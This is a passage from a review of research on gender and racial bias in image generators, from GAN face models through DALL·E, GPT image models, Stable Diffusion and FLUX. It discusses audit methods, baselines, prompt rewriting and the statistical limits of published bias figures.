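Truncation with $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, and with $\gamma = 0$ it makes every face essentially the average one. The crowdworkers labelled 4% of the faces in FFHQ as Black and 69% as white. A model trained on FFHQ also produced about 4% Black faces without truncation, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ it produced none. In the model trained on mostly Black faces, truncation increased the Black majority. Truncation therefore favours whichever group is larger, and a balanced training set would largely avoid the problem.

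Developers still have a reason to use truncation. In paired comparisons, raters judged the more heavily truncated image ($\gamma = 0.5$) more realistic 58.7% of the time. Maluleke and colleagues asked whether guidance strength, the similar setting in diffusion models, would have the same effect. The 2026 tests of FLUX.2 suggest that it has that effect mainly for male majorities.

The two studies differ mainly on whether a GAN exaggerates the skew before anyone applies truncation. Network design probably explains much of the difference, because DCGAN shifted the mix most, ProGAN less, and StyleGAN2-ADA not detectably. However, the teams used different faces and labels, and neither tested all three designs on the same data. Even when a GAN's output matches the shares in its training data, the network may not treat all faces alike. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network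 Discriminator* (2024) found that StyleGAN3's discriminator scores correlated strongly with colour and brightness, and argues that the discriminator's biases do not merely reflect the training data.

### Association tests for images

*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) examined what image models learn about groups beyond how often each group appears. It tested two models trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web photos, without its labels. OpenAI's iGPT predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text, and can complete a partial picture. Google's SimCLRv2 learns to recognise altered copies of the same photo and does not generate images.

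Caliskan and two co-authors had adapted the implicit association test to word embeddings in 2017, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity, and the new study did the same for embeddings of images. To test whether a model links men with careers and women with family, the researchers collected pictures of men ($X$), women ($Y$), careers ($A$) and families ($B$). For each picture $w$ of a person, they computed how much closer it lies to careers than to families:

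$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the average scores for men and women, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

To judge significance, they reshuffled the pictures between $X$ and $Y$ and checked how often chance produced as large a difference.

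The test of careers and family gave a $d$ of 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2. Both models also linked Black people with weapons and white people with tools. At least one model matched the known human bias in 8 of 15 tests. Ten of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance alone.

Results for particular groups are less reliable because some tests used very few pictures. The disability test, which found no significant bias, had four pictures per group. The choice of pictures can also change the direction of a result. With six pictures each of white and Black people, iGPT tended to link Black people with pleasant things, though not significantly ($d = -0.62$). With a different set of 40 pictures per group, it strongly linked white people with pleasant things ($d = 1.16$).

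Steed and Caliskan then tested how iGPT completes pictures of five male and five female faces, all artificial so as not to sexualise real people. They cropped each picture below the neck and had the model complete it eight times. Of the 40 completions for women, 52.5% showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 for men, 7.5% showed a bare chest or a low-cut top, and 42.5% showed a suit or other career clothing. This is an early measurement of depiction bias, a difference in how a model shows people of different groups when the input already specifies who they are.

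The difference is large, but completions of the same face are not independent, so the evidence rests on five faces per gender. The experiment also shows that an association test on a model's embeddings cannot replace examining its images. The researchers took their embeddings from a middle layer of iGPT, where its description of objects is most accurate. The layer that predicts pixels showed very little significant bias, yet the completed pictures were heavily stereotyped.

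### What auditors could not test without text

None of these generators accepted a written description, so an auditor could not ask for "an engineer" and see who appeared. To study one occupation, Jain and colleagues had to collect thousands of headshots and train models on them. Repeating this for the 45 occupations in the 2015 search study would have required a separate collection of photos for each. Traits such as "poor" or "attractive" would have been harder to study, because someone would first have had to choose which real people to photograph as examples.

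Auditors also could not change "man" to "woman" in a request and keep the rest the same. Steed and Caliskan had to start from different faces, which may have differed in apparent age, pose or lighting as well as gender. Most of the GANs produced only close-up faces, which show little of a person's clothing, posture or surroundings. Because the GANs had no text encoder, auditors could not test whether the wording of a request itself introduces a stereotype.

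## OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and the first tests of a text-to-image system, 2022

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI gave a small group of people access to DALL·E 2, a text-to-image diffusion model. Unlike earlier face generators, it let users type "a lawyer" and see what kind of person the model depicted. OpenAI published a document on the model's risks and limitations with the release, so much of the early evidence about its stereotypes came from the developer.

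### The risk document and the limits on faces

The document showed sample pictures for several neutral prompts. According to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, "CEO" returned only white-looking men in business suits, and "nurse" and "personal assistant" returned women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reproduced two more examples, for lawyers and for a flight attendant. OpenAI acknowledged that the outputs "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes". It warned that the system could also erase or denigrate groups, work less well for them, or subject them to indignity.

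Sample pictures show that a stereotype occurs but not how often, and OpenAI called its analysis preliminary. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the field had no standard metrics for bias.

Before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers in February to "red team" the system, or deliberately look for its flaws. One of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first. OpenAI agreed and gave access to about 400 people, made up of its own staff and board members and selected academics and artists, for non-commercial use only. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, said that no one had a foolproof answer to bias and that much of the work was telling users about the remaining limitations. He also said that some researchers at the company wanted to release the model because competitors were catching up.

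OpenAI also restricted what early users could show to others. By mid-May, they had made more than 3 million images. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, wrote that OpenAI had asked users not to share photorealistic images with faces while it worked on the biases the model had learned from its training data. She believed the rule limited harm but gave no figures to support this. The rule also made it harder for outsiders to study bias, because realistic faces best show whom a model depicts.

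OpenAI lifted the restriction on 21 June. In an email to testers obtained by Vice, it attributed the change to two new safeguards against deceptive images. By then the system could block attempts to depict public figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. Such safeguards make it harder to fake a picture of a politician, but they don't address stereotypes, which Jang had given as the reason for the restriction.

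### How filtering removed images of women

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after removing those that its classifiers flagged as violent or sexual. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even if they also removed many harmless ones. The company reasoned that a model can learn something new later but can't easily forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

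OpenAI tested the effect of the filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered images and the other on the filtered ones. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered images produced more men than women, while the version trained on filtered images produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why its filter for sexual content might remove more images of women than of men. Even if the original data contained equal numbers of women and men, more of the images of women might be sexualised. The classifiers might also be biased and flag harmless images of women more often. The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

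These figures confirm the direction of the effect, but they seem too small to explain the result for CEOs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or about 48%, of the mentions afterwards. Perhaps the filters removed a larger share of the women in business settings, or the model exaggerated a small change in its data. OpenAI gave no image counts for the "ceo" prompt, so part of the difference could be chance.

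OpenAI remedied this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It explained the idea with a hypothetical dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dog images and 50% of the cat images, two thirds of the remaining images show cats, and counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

Real images do not come with a list of the features to rebalance, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. It drew equal numbers from each, and calculated the weight of an image $x$ as

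$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because similar images are four times as common in that collection as in the filtered one.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would identify all the surviving images and give them the same weight, which would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, the encoder described earlier. It could recognise broad kinds of image that the filter had made less common, but not exactly which images the filter had removed.

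With the weights applied, one of the two words was 1% less frequent than in the original data and the other was 1% more frequent. OpenAI's post lists the words in inconsistent order, so it is unclear which was which. After further training with the weights, the filtered GLIDE model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had shown bias.

OpenAI was only trying to undo the effect of its own filter, so its baseline was the unfiltered training data. A model that matched this baseline would still show mostly male CEOs. The caption counts are also an indirect measure, since they measure how often people wrote "woman", not which women the model learned to draw or what they were doing.

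### The July 2022 change and the words on the signs

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt, such as OpenAI's example "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level", which left unclear whether it had changed the model, the prompt or the choice of finished images.

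Within a day, users worked out that OpenAI was altering some of their prompts. Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells* that Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". Some of the images showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Any word added to the end of the prompt would become the text for the sign, so Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words for gender and race to some prompts, but not all.

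Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A request for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign produced one of a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

The model might have produced these words from its training data. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, thought this unlikely because generated images rarely contained coherent text unless the prompt supplied it. The evidence was still a handful of striking pictures that users had chosen to share, so it could not show how often the product added words, or in what proportions.

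An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that DALL·E 2 added a race and gender to prompts describing a generic person, "with weights based on the world's population". This was an early case of prompt rewriting in a widely known image generator, and Google later did something similar in Gemini.

World population differs from the three baselines that auditors commonly use. For gender, it nearly matches equal shares, so about half of the generated firefighters would be women, far above their share of the job in most countries. For race, the result depends on which categories OpenAI used and how it counted the people in each, and OpenAI published neither.

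The only result OpenAI announced was that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If this compares two percentages, the starting figure cannot have been above 8.3%, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The claim fits a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. In the first case, users would still have said most of the time that the images were not diverse after the change.

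OpenAI did not publish the starting figure, the number of users or the prompts. The measure was also worded so loosely that a viewer could reasonably answer yes to a set of four images in which one person looked different from the others. A high score therefore would not show whether the images matched the world's population, whether women appeared as often as men, or whether the people added by the rewriting looked like stereotypes.

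Critics disagreed about whether the change was worth making. Sandra Wachter, of the University of Oxford, called it "a sticking plaster" that didn't address the social causes of the bias. Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, considered it "better than nothing" in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, because people see only the output. Her argument is persuasive where the harm comes from repeatedly seeing the same kind of face, but weaker for prompts that the product fails to recognise as neutral, because the model still has the associations it learned.

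Offert and Phan object that OpenAI fixed the user rather than the model. They also argue that the uniform images were not an error, because the model accurately portrays the whiteness that has long dominated Western visual culture. They support this with cultural theory and offer no measurements. OpenAI's filtering experiment counts against part of this argument. OpenAI's choice to filter the training data made the model show CEOs as men more often than the same model trained on unfiltered data did, so a skew in the output does not necessarily reflect the culture accurately.

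The secrecy also made the system harder to audit. Someone who tested the prompt "a doctor" before and after 18 July would have been testing two different systems, and after that date they could not see the full prompt behind any image. Mhairi Aitken, of the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar complaint about transparency to New Scientist. OpenAI refused the magazine's request for access to run its own tests.

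### The first academic measures

Researchers who wanted to test a text-to-image model systematically needed one they could run themselves. In *DALL-EVAL*, Cho, Zala and Bansal chose four with public code: Stable Diffusion, Karlo, minDALL-E and a small imitation of OpenAI's first DALL-E. Others could repeat their procedure, but their results cannot be used to check OpenAI's figures because they did not test DALL·E 2.

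They wrote prompts such as "a person who works as a nurse" for 83 professions, then repeated each with "a man" and "a woman" in place of "a person". Three prompts without a profession brought the total to 252. With nine images per prompt, each model produced 2,268 images. The "person" prompts showed whom a model associated with a job, and the other two versions showed how it depicted men and women described as having the same job. Comparing the "man" and "woman" versions was an early use of counterfactual prompts.

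The researchers labelled gender by asking BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each person looked male or female. They used only two labels because they thought even humans cannot reliably recognise a wider range of genders from appearance.

The researchers used one program to find the face and another to estimate the lighting, so that skin would not be classed as dark just because the photo was. They then calculated a standard measure of skin tone from the corrected colour and assigned the nearest of the ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which is finer than the six Fitzpatrick types in Gender Shades. Like Buolamwini and Gebru, they avoided racial labels. The automatic labels correlated highly with human judgements.

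The models tended to show receptionists as women and plumbers as men, and they put women in skirts and men in suits. To express the overall bias as a number, Cho and colleagues measured how far the labels were from an even distribution. A simple distance of this kind is the mean absolute deviation. With $k$ categories and a share $p_i$ in each, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\,p_i - \frac{1}{k}\right|$$

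If seven of nine plumbers are men, their share is 0.78 and $D$ is 0.28. The highest possible value for two genders is 0.5.

Nine images are too few for a reliable score on a single profession. A model that generated men and women with equal probability would still have an average $D$ of about 0.14 because of chance imbalances in such a small sample. The problem is worse for skin tone, since nine images cannot cover ten shades. A model that generated each shade with equal probability would average about 0.08 out of a maximum of 0.18. Averaging over 83 professions makes the total more stable but does not remove this upward shift, so a score above zero is not in itself evidence of bias.

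An even distribution is also a demanding standard. Cho and colleagues defended it by arguing that these professions should not be tied to a gender or skin tone. For gender, it is the familiar baseline of equal shares. For skin tone, it requires equal numbers of people in each of ten shades, which may not match the population of any country.

Hritik Bansal and co-authors (2022) tested whether users could make the images more varied by adding ethical instructions to neutral prompts, for example that anyone can be a lawyer irrespective of gender. They compared the results with images from the original prompts and reported that the added instructions produced images of diverse social groups. Unlike OpenAI's July change, the instruction names no group, so the model determines which groups appear. A change in the images does not prove that the model understood the instruction, since the word "gender"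 alone could have altered the prompt's embedding. Cho and colleagues presented their test as a complement to such work because it measured what models do without any intervention.

### From DALL·E 3 to the GPT image models

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document about the new system's risks, openly describes prompt rewriting, which had previously been secret. ChatGPT expanded each request before passing it to the image model, and OpenAI instructed it to describe more varied people when the user had not specified them. The company had found in an early trial that the people in users' images were mostly white, young and female. It also narrowed its broad filters for sexual and violent training images, partly because they had removed so many pictures of women.

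The card includes a numerical bias test that scores the rewritten prompts, not the finished pictures. It checks whether ChatGPT added race and gender where it should have, and in what proportions. The score was 60.8 with the original instructions and 64.0 with improved ones. A second rewrite by a specially trained language model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so they do not show what share of the pictures would contain women or Black people.

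OpenAI also published some failures of the method. A request for tiny potato kings produced a Filipino man and a white woman among the potato citizens. In a prompt for two musicians, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African did not have this effect. Blind and deaf people often appeared with their eyes or ears covered. Adding a race to the prompt does not correct this last stereotype, which concerns how the model depicts a group the user has already named.

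The March 2025 card for image generation in GPT-4o contains far more data about the images themselves. OpenAI compared the new system with DALL·E 3 using neutral prompts for one person, such as "a doctor", and for groups. The table gives the main results for prompts about one person.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| Prompts that gave both genders in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
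| Gender entropy (1 = even split) | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

The figure of 14% women for DALL·E 3 seems inconsistent with the 2023 card, in which OpenAI described a tendency to show women. The most likely reason is that the earlier finding came from prompts that trial users chose, while the later one came from a fixed set of neutral descriptions. The figure of 90% white is also surprising, because ChatGPT was supposed to diversify the prompts, and OpenAI did not explain it.

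Entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over $k$ categories:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

A split of 21% women and 79% men has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27. Both figures can be right if OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, as its description suggests. An entropy of 0.27 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5, so the typical prompt would have been much more one-sided than the overall share implies, with many of the women concentrated in a few prompts.

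The count of prompts that produced both genders supports the same conclusion. For 54% of the prompts about one person, all 20 images from GPT-4o showed the same gender. This is a lenient test, because a prompt passes if even one of its 20 images shows a different gender from the rest. A model that drew a woman only 5% of the time would pass for about 64% of prompts.

OpenAI concluded that the new system was less biased than DALL·E 3 on all of its metrics. The images were more varied overall, but the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% in images of one person and from 13% to 4% in images of groups.

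The 2025 card also introduced a test for the opposite error, adding variety that the prompt rules out. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", OpenAI checked whether the people had the expected attributes, and the score rose from 92% for DALL·E 3 to 97%. OpenAI also expected no variation for "a stereotypical Indian person", so a model scores higher if it reproduces the stereotype on request. This may be what the user wants, but it is not evidence of less bias.

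In the same card, OpenAI called entropy and the frequency of mixed outputs its key metrics for future progress on gender. Neither metric appears in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published that April, or in its September card for Images 2.5. The two later cards also drop the share of each gender, race and skin tone, and the test of historical accuracy.

Both cards instead report how often the system lets through images that violate OpenAI's policies. For Images 2.0, the safeguards caught 96.1% of such images in the standard mode. These tests would not flag a hundred pictures of doctors who were all white men, because such pictures violate no policy. Independent auditors have since counted who appears in images from GPT Image models.

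## Stereotypes in Stable Diffusion and the dispute over amplification

Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022. Anyone could download the model and search the LAION captions and images it was trained on, whereas OpenAI did not let outsiders inspect DALL·E 2 or its training images. Stable Diffusion soon became the usual subject of bias audits. Researchers could measure amplification by comparing its pictures with either the workforce or the training images. There is plenty of evidence that the pictures are more skewed than the workforce, but the claim that they are also more skewed than the training images was seriously challenged in 2023.

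### Traits, jobs and household objects

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts that began "A photo of the face of" and generated 100 images for each. Ten of the prompts described a person by a trait, an activity or a label. "An attractive person" produced faces with features such as pale skin, blue eyes and long straight hair. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown-skinned men with dark hair and beards.

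The researchers published a random sample of images for each of these prompts but no counts, and they looked for striking cases. They argue that vivid examples move people to act more than base rates do. The examples are good evidence that these stereotypes exist and are easy to trigger, but we can't tell from ten hand-picked prompts how often ordinary descriptions trigger one.

For jobs, the researchers counted the generated faces by gender and race. They ran photos of people who had stated their own gender and race through CLIP and averaged the embeddings for each group. They then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. This method labeled 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US. It labeled all 100 nurses, all 100 housekeepers and all 100 flight attendants as women. The racial shares are less reliable than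 the gender shares because the method had averages only for white, Black and Asian people, so a face that looked Latino or Middle Eastern had to be given one of those three labels.

The results for cooks and chefs are hard to explain as an exaggeration of real differences. In the US figures, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but the model produced mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the model's images reflect prestige as well as the existing imbalance. One pair of jobs is weak evidence for such a general claim, though the results for pilots and housekeepers also support it.

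Journalists at Bloomberg used much the same design in 2023, comparing Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers with US government statistics.

Bianchi and colleagues also generated household objects. They compared a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a kitchen", with versions that added "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa". Measured by CLIP embeddings, 96% of the plain-prompt kitchens, 99% of the front doors and all of the backyards were closest to the North American version. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) ran a similar test on everyday scenes in 12 countries, with both Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. Scenes from Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were the furthest from the default. Both tests compare a model's default images with its own images of each place, so they show which places the default resembles but not whether the model's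 American kitchens resemble real ones.

### Eight occupations out of 43

Naik and Nushi compared images of more occupations with US workforce data. For each occupation, three crowdworkers labelled each of the first 50 images that showed a person. The share of women in the images fell within five percentage points of the US figure for 8 of 43 occupations with DALL·E 2 and for 7 with Stable Diffusion.

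Fifty images per job are too few for a reliable test against so narrow a band. If women hold half of the positions in a job and a model generates women at exactly that rate, its 50 images will still miss the band about half the time by chance. If all 43 jobs were balanced like this, a perfect model would pass on only about 22 of them, and on somewhat more if the jobs were lopsided. Scores of 8 and 7 are still far too low to be explained by chance, but a fair model would not be expected to score 43.

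The shares of women in the models' pictures nevertheless correlated strongly with those in the workforce, at 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. The two results are compatible because a correlation is high when the jobs with more women in reality also have more women in the pictures, even if the model pushes mostly male jobs towards 0% women and mostly female jobs towards 100%. For example, DALL·E 2 showed almost no women among CEOs and computer programmers. Not every error exaggerated the stereotype. Stable Diffusion showed a higher share of women among pilots and police officers than the US workforce has.

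Naik and Nushi's results for race conflict with those of Bianchi and colleagues, who reported that DALL·E 2 showed a range of skin tones for jobs and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Naik and Nushi found no Black people in DALL·E 2's images for 72% of occupations, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion. They used OpenAI's API, which may not have rewritten prompts in the same way as the public website. Finding no Black people in 50 images of an occupation is also compatible with a true share of up to about 6%, so a larger sample may have included a few for some of these jobs.

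Naik and Nushi also had crowdworkers label DALL·E 2's pictures for personality traits. Prompts for an "intelligent", "rational" or "decisive" person gave only men, while "sensitive" and "affectionate" gave at least as many women as men. This resembles the stereotype of competent men and warm women, but part of it may reflect a default to men, since the all-male traits also included "gullible" and "boastful".

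### When rewording the prompt fails

Asking for something other than the default does not always work. Bianchi and colleagues tried "a white poor person", and most of the faces still had darker skin, though some now had blue eyes. They asked for an African man with a "fancy house" and then with a "mansion", and still got a simple or broken-down building. When they described the man as "wealthy", he appeared in a suit, but the house stayed the same. Google's image search could find a photo of an African man in front of a mansion, so such pictures did exist on the web.

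Adding "from diverse cultures" worked better for some prompts. It produced more varied images of software developers and flight attendants, but images for "terrorist" and "exotic person" kept their stereotyped features. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model takes "diverse" to mean different from a white American norm. They also claim that the model is fundamentally unable to separate poverty from Blackness, but a few reworded prompts cannot establish this.

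Naik and Nushi used automatic labels to measure how often images failed to match the gender stated in the prompt. In two of the worst cases for Stable Diffusion, 24% of the images for "a female police officer" showed men, and 60% of those for "a male administrative assistant" showed women. DALL·E 2 made such errors less often, at a rate of around 5% for several jobs. Some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes, but these would have to be very common to account for the 60% figure.

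Rewording a prompt can also affect image quality. Naik and Nushi compared the generated pictures with Bing search results for the same gendered job titles, using a standard measure of similarity between sets of images. The match was usually better when the prompt named the gender that the model already favoured for that job. DALL·E 2's female announcers, for example, looked much alike, and most appeared East Asian. A model that generates the right number of women may therefore still depict them less well or with less variety than men.

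### Comparing the model with its training images

All of these comparisons used either the US workforce or the model's own output as the baseline, so they cannot show whether the model exaggerates the skew in its training images or only reproduces it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated 500 images per occupation for each of four neutral prompts and compared these with 500 training images per occupation whose captions contained the job title. They used CLIP to label gender in both sets.

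If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, the amplification for a job is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

For "engineer", $G$ was about 10 and $T$ about 25, so $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ percentage points. Version 1.4 amplified the skew by 12.57 points on average, excluding jobs that lean towards one gender in the training data and the other in the output.

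The researchers noticed that the training captions often indicated gender, while the prompts did not. Almost 60% of the captions revealed the person's gender, and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Many of the women therefore appear in the training data under a phrase like "female mechanic", while the auditor prompts the model with only "mechanic". Counting those women in the baseline makes the training data for the bare word look more balanced than they are, so the comparison overstates how much the model amplifies the bias.

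The effect is clearest for engineers. Women made up about 40% of the training images of engineers whose captions indicated gender and about 10% of those whose captions did not. The model's output was also about 10% women, so it did not amplify the imbalance found in training images whose captions resembled the prompt.

The training captions differed from the prompts in more than gender words. Captions with the word "president" often refer to the head of a company or an association, but the model generates a head of state from the bare prompt. To correct for this, the researchers used a language model to pick the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. The table gives the average amplification, in percentage points, for each choice of training images.

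| Training images in the comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the job title | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that do not indicate gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions that do not indicate gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 disappears, and the rest depends on the prompt's wording. The remaining amplification was 8.72 points with "a portrait photo of" but only 1.11 points with "a photo of the face of", which is too little to distinguish from zero.

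Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts. Average amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the problem, because many of those captions state the gender and the generated images nearly always match it. For captions that do not indicate gender, amplification was 2.05 points. The researchers describe this test as a lower bound, since few users write prompts that match training captions.

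The argument has weak points. The language model that picked the closest captions may encode stereotypes of its own and could favour images that already resemble the output. OpenAI trained CLIP's text encoder on a separate dataset that it never released, so nobody can check how much of the remaining skew comes from that data. Another team matched training images to prompts by image content instead of captions, and did find amplification.

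The central point about captions is still convincing. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it surprises them and leave it out when it doesn't, so the model learns to associate "engineer" on its own with men. A user who types "engineer" still gets about 10% women, far fewer than in the full set of training pictures of engineers, but the evidence undermines the claim that the network itself creates most of that gap. It also suggests a remedy: rewriting the training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

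Later researchers have not always taken the correction into account. In their 2026 survey, Smith and colleagues still give the fall from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, without mentioning the captions.

### Everyday prompts and newer models

Girrbach and colleagues tested three newer versions of Stable Diffusion and two versions of Flux with 3,217 neutral prompts covering everyday life as well as work. For most occupations, the models showed almost only men. For objects, the share of women varied much less and centred on about 40%. The models leaned towards men overall, but an audit of jobs alone would overstate how much.

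The images of activities followed traditional gender roles. Women made up about 88% of the people in images of baby care and 68% in images of laundry, but only 8% in images of car maintenance. For prompts about making or worrying about money, the figure was 24%. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

It is harder to say whether these shares exaggerate real life. Girrbach and colleagues compared the results for jobs with labour statistics and found that the models often amplified the existing skew. No comparable statistics cover all of their other prompts, and for household chores they relied largely on a study from 1989. They hypothesise that the models amplify the skew there too. Video games are one of the clearer cases. Women appeared in only about 9% of the images, although the research they cite finds that the belief that gamers are mostly male is more stereotype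 than fact.

In September 2026, *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four generations of Stable Diffusion under the same conditions. It used 20 jobs, five phrasings and 20 seeds for each model, which gave 8,000 images in total. Software labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even in the ten jobs the study classed as historically female, it labelled 57.6% as men. The table shows that the results did not improve steadily across generations. Its last two columns are averages over the 20 jobs, in percentage points.

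| Version | Labelled as men | Women compared with the workforce | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | 28.9 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 | 32.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | 29.1 |

SD 3 Medium is almost seven points closer to the workforce than SD 1.5 but no closer to equal shares, so whether it is an improvement depends on the baseline. Most of the change came from jobs that women mostly hold. Women made up 55% of the teachers and social workers from SD 3 Medium, up from a clear minority in the earlier versions. The share of men among pilots also rose, from 80–88% to 98%. A model can therefore approach the labour statistics while its pictures become more segregated by gender.

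One of the researchers checked the software's labels on only 50 images and agreed with 48 of them, which is consistent with an error rate from below 1% to about 14%. The study covered 80 combinations of job and version, so the sample had fewer than one image per combination on average and could not reveal errors concentrated in a particular job. Random errors of this size could not produce the overall male share of 76.4%, but they could matter for jobs near an even split. The confidence interval for the overall share, 75.1% to 78.7%, is not centred on that figure. A standard calculation gives about 75.5% to 77.3%.

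Two other findings need caution. SDXL produced the largest share of men, but the researchers ran it at 512 by 512 pixels, and its developers designed it for 1024 by 1024. This setting may have affected the result. The study also reports that newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing, and that this sensitivity is greatest for historically female jobs. Part of that sensitivity is probably noise, because many of those jobs were close to an even split. With 20 images per phrasing, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, while a share near 100% has a much smaller one.

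### Guidance strength as a source of skew

All four versions in that comparison ran at a guidance strength of 7.5. A single setting cannot separate the guidance bias from the model bias, the two parts into which Kim and colleagues split the total skew. Let $Q_w$ be the share of women at guidance strength $w$, $Q_{ref}$ the share at a reference setting, and $T$ the target:

$$Q_w - T = (Q_w - Q_{ref}) + (Q_{ref} - T)$$

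The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. Suppose a model shows 30% women at the reference setting and 20% at the user's preferred setting, and the target is 50%. The total bias is then −30 points, with −10 from guidance and −20 from the model.

The team also tested its explanation that guidance favours men because the model leans towards women when it has no prompt. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance tended to reduce the share of women in any job that started below about 63% women. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men to cancel the lean, this turning point fell to 50%. On SD 3, the same change lowered it from 61% to 52%. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect moved as predicted.

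Guidance may account for some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues could not explain, since they measured amplification at a fixed guidance setting. Nobody has repeated their comparison with training captions across several settings, so how much guidance contributes is unknown.

Guidance also affects models that have already been corrected for bias. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to reduce gender bias at a guidance setting of 7.5. Between settings of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women in its images still varied by an average of 19.3 percentage points per job. Adjusting the empty prompt cut this variation to 9.4 points. On the uncorrected FLUX.2, the same adjustment roughly halved the variation, but most of the skew remained. At each job's most skewed setting, the average distance from an even gender split fell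 only from 44.3 to 36 points.

### What should count as a pass

Most of these audits set a target but no threshold for passing. Smith and colleagues call this target fairness. Threshold fairness adds a tolerance and a rule for deciding whether a model falls within it, ideally one that allows for sampling and labelling error. They think a target is enough for exploring a problem or comparing models. Anyone who claims that a model is fair, or fit for release, should also have to set a threshold.

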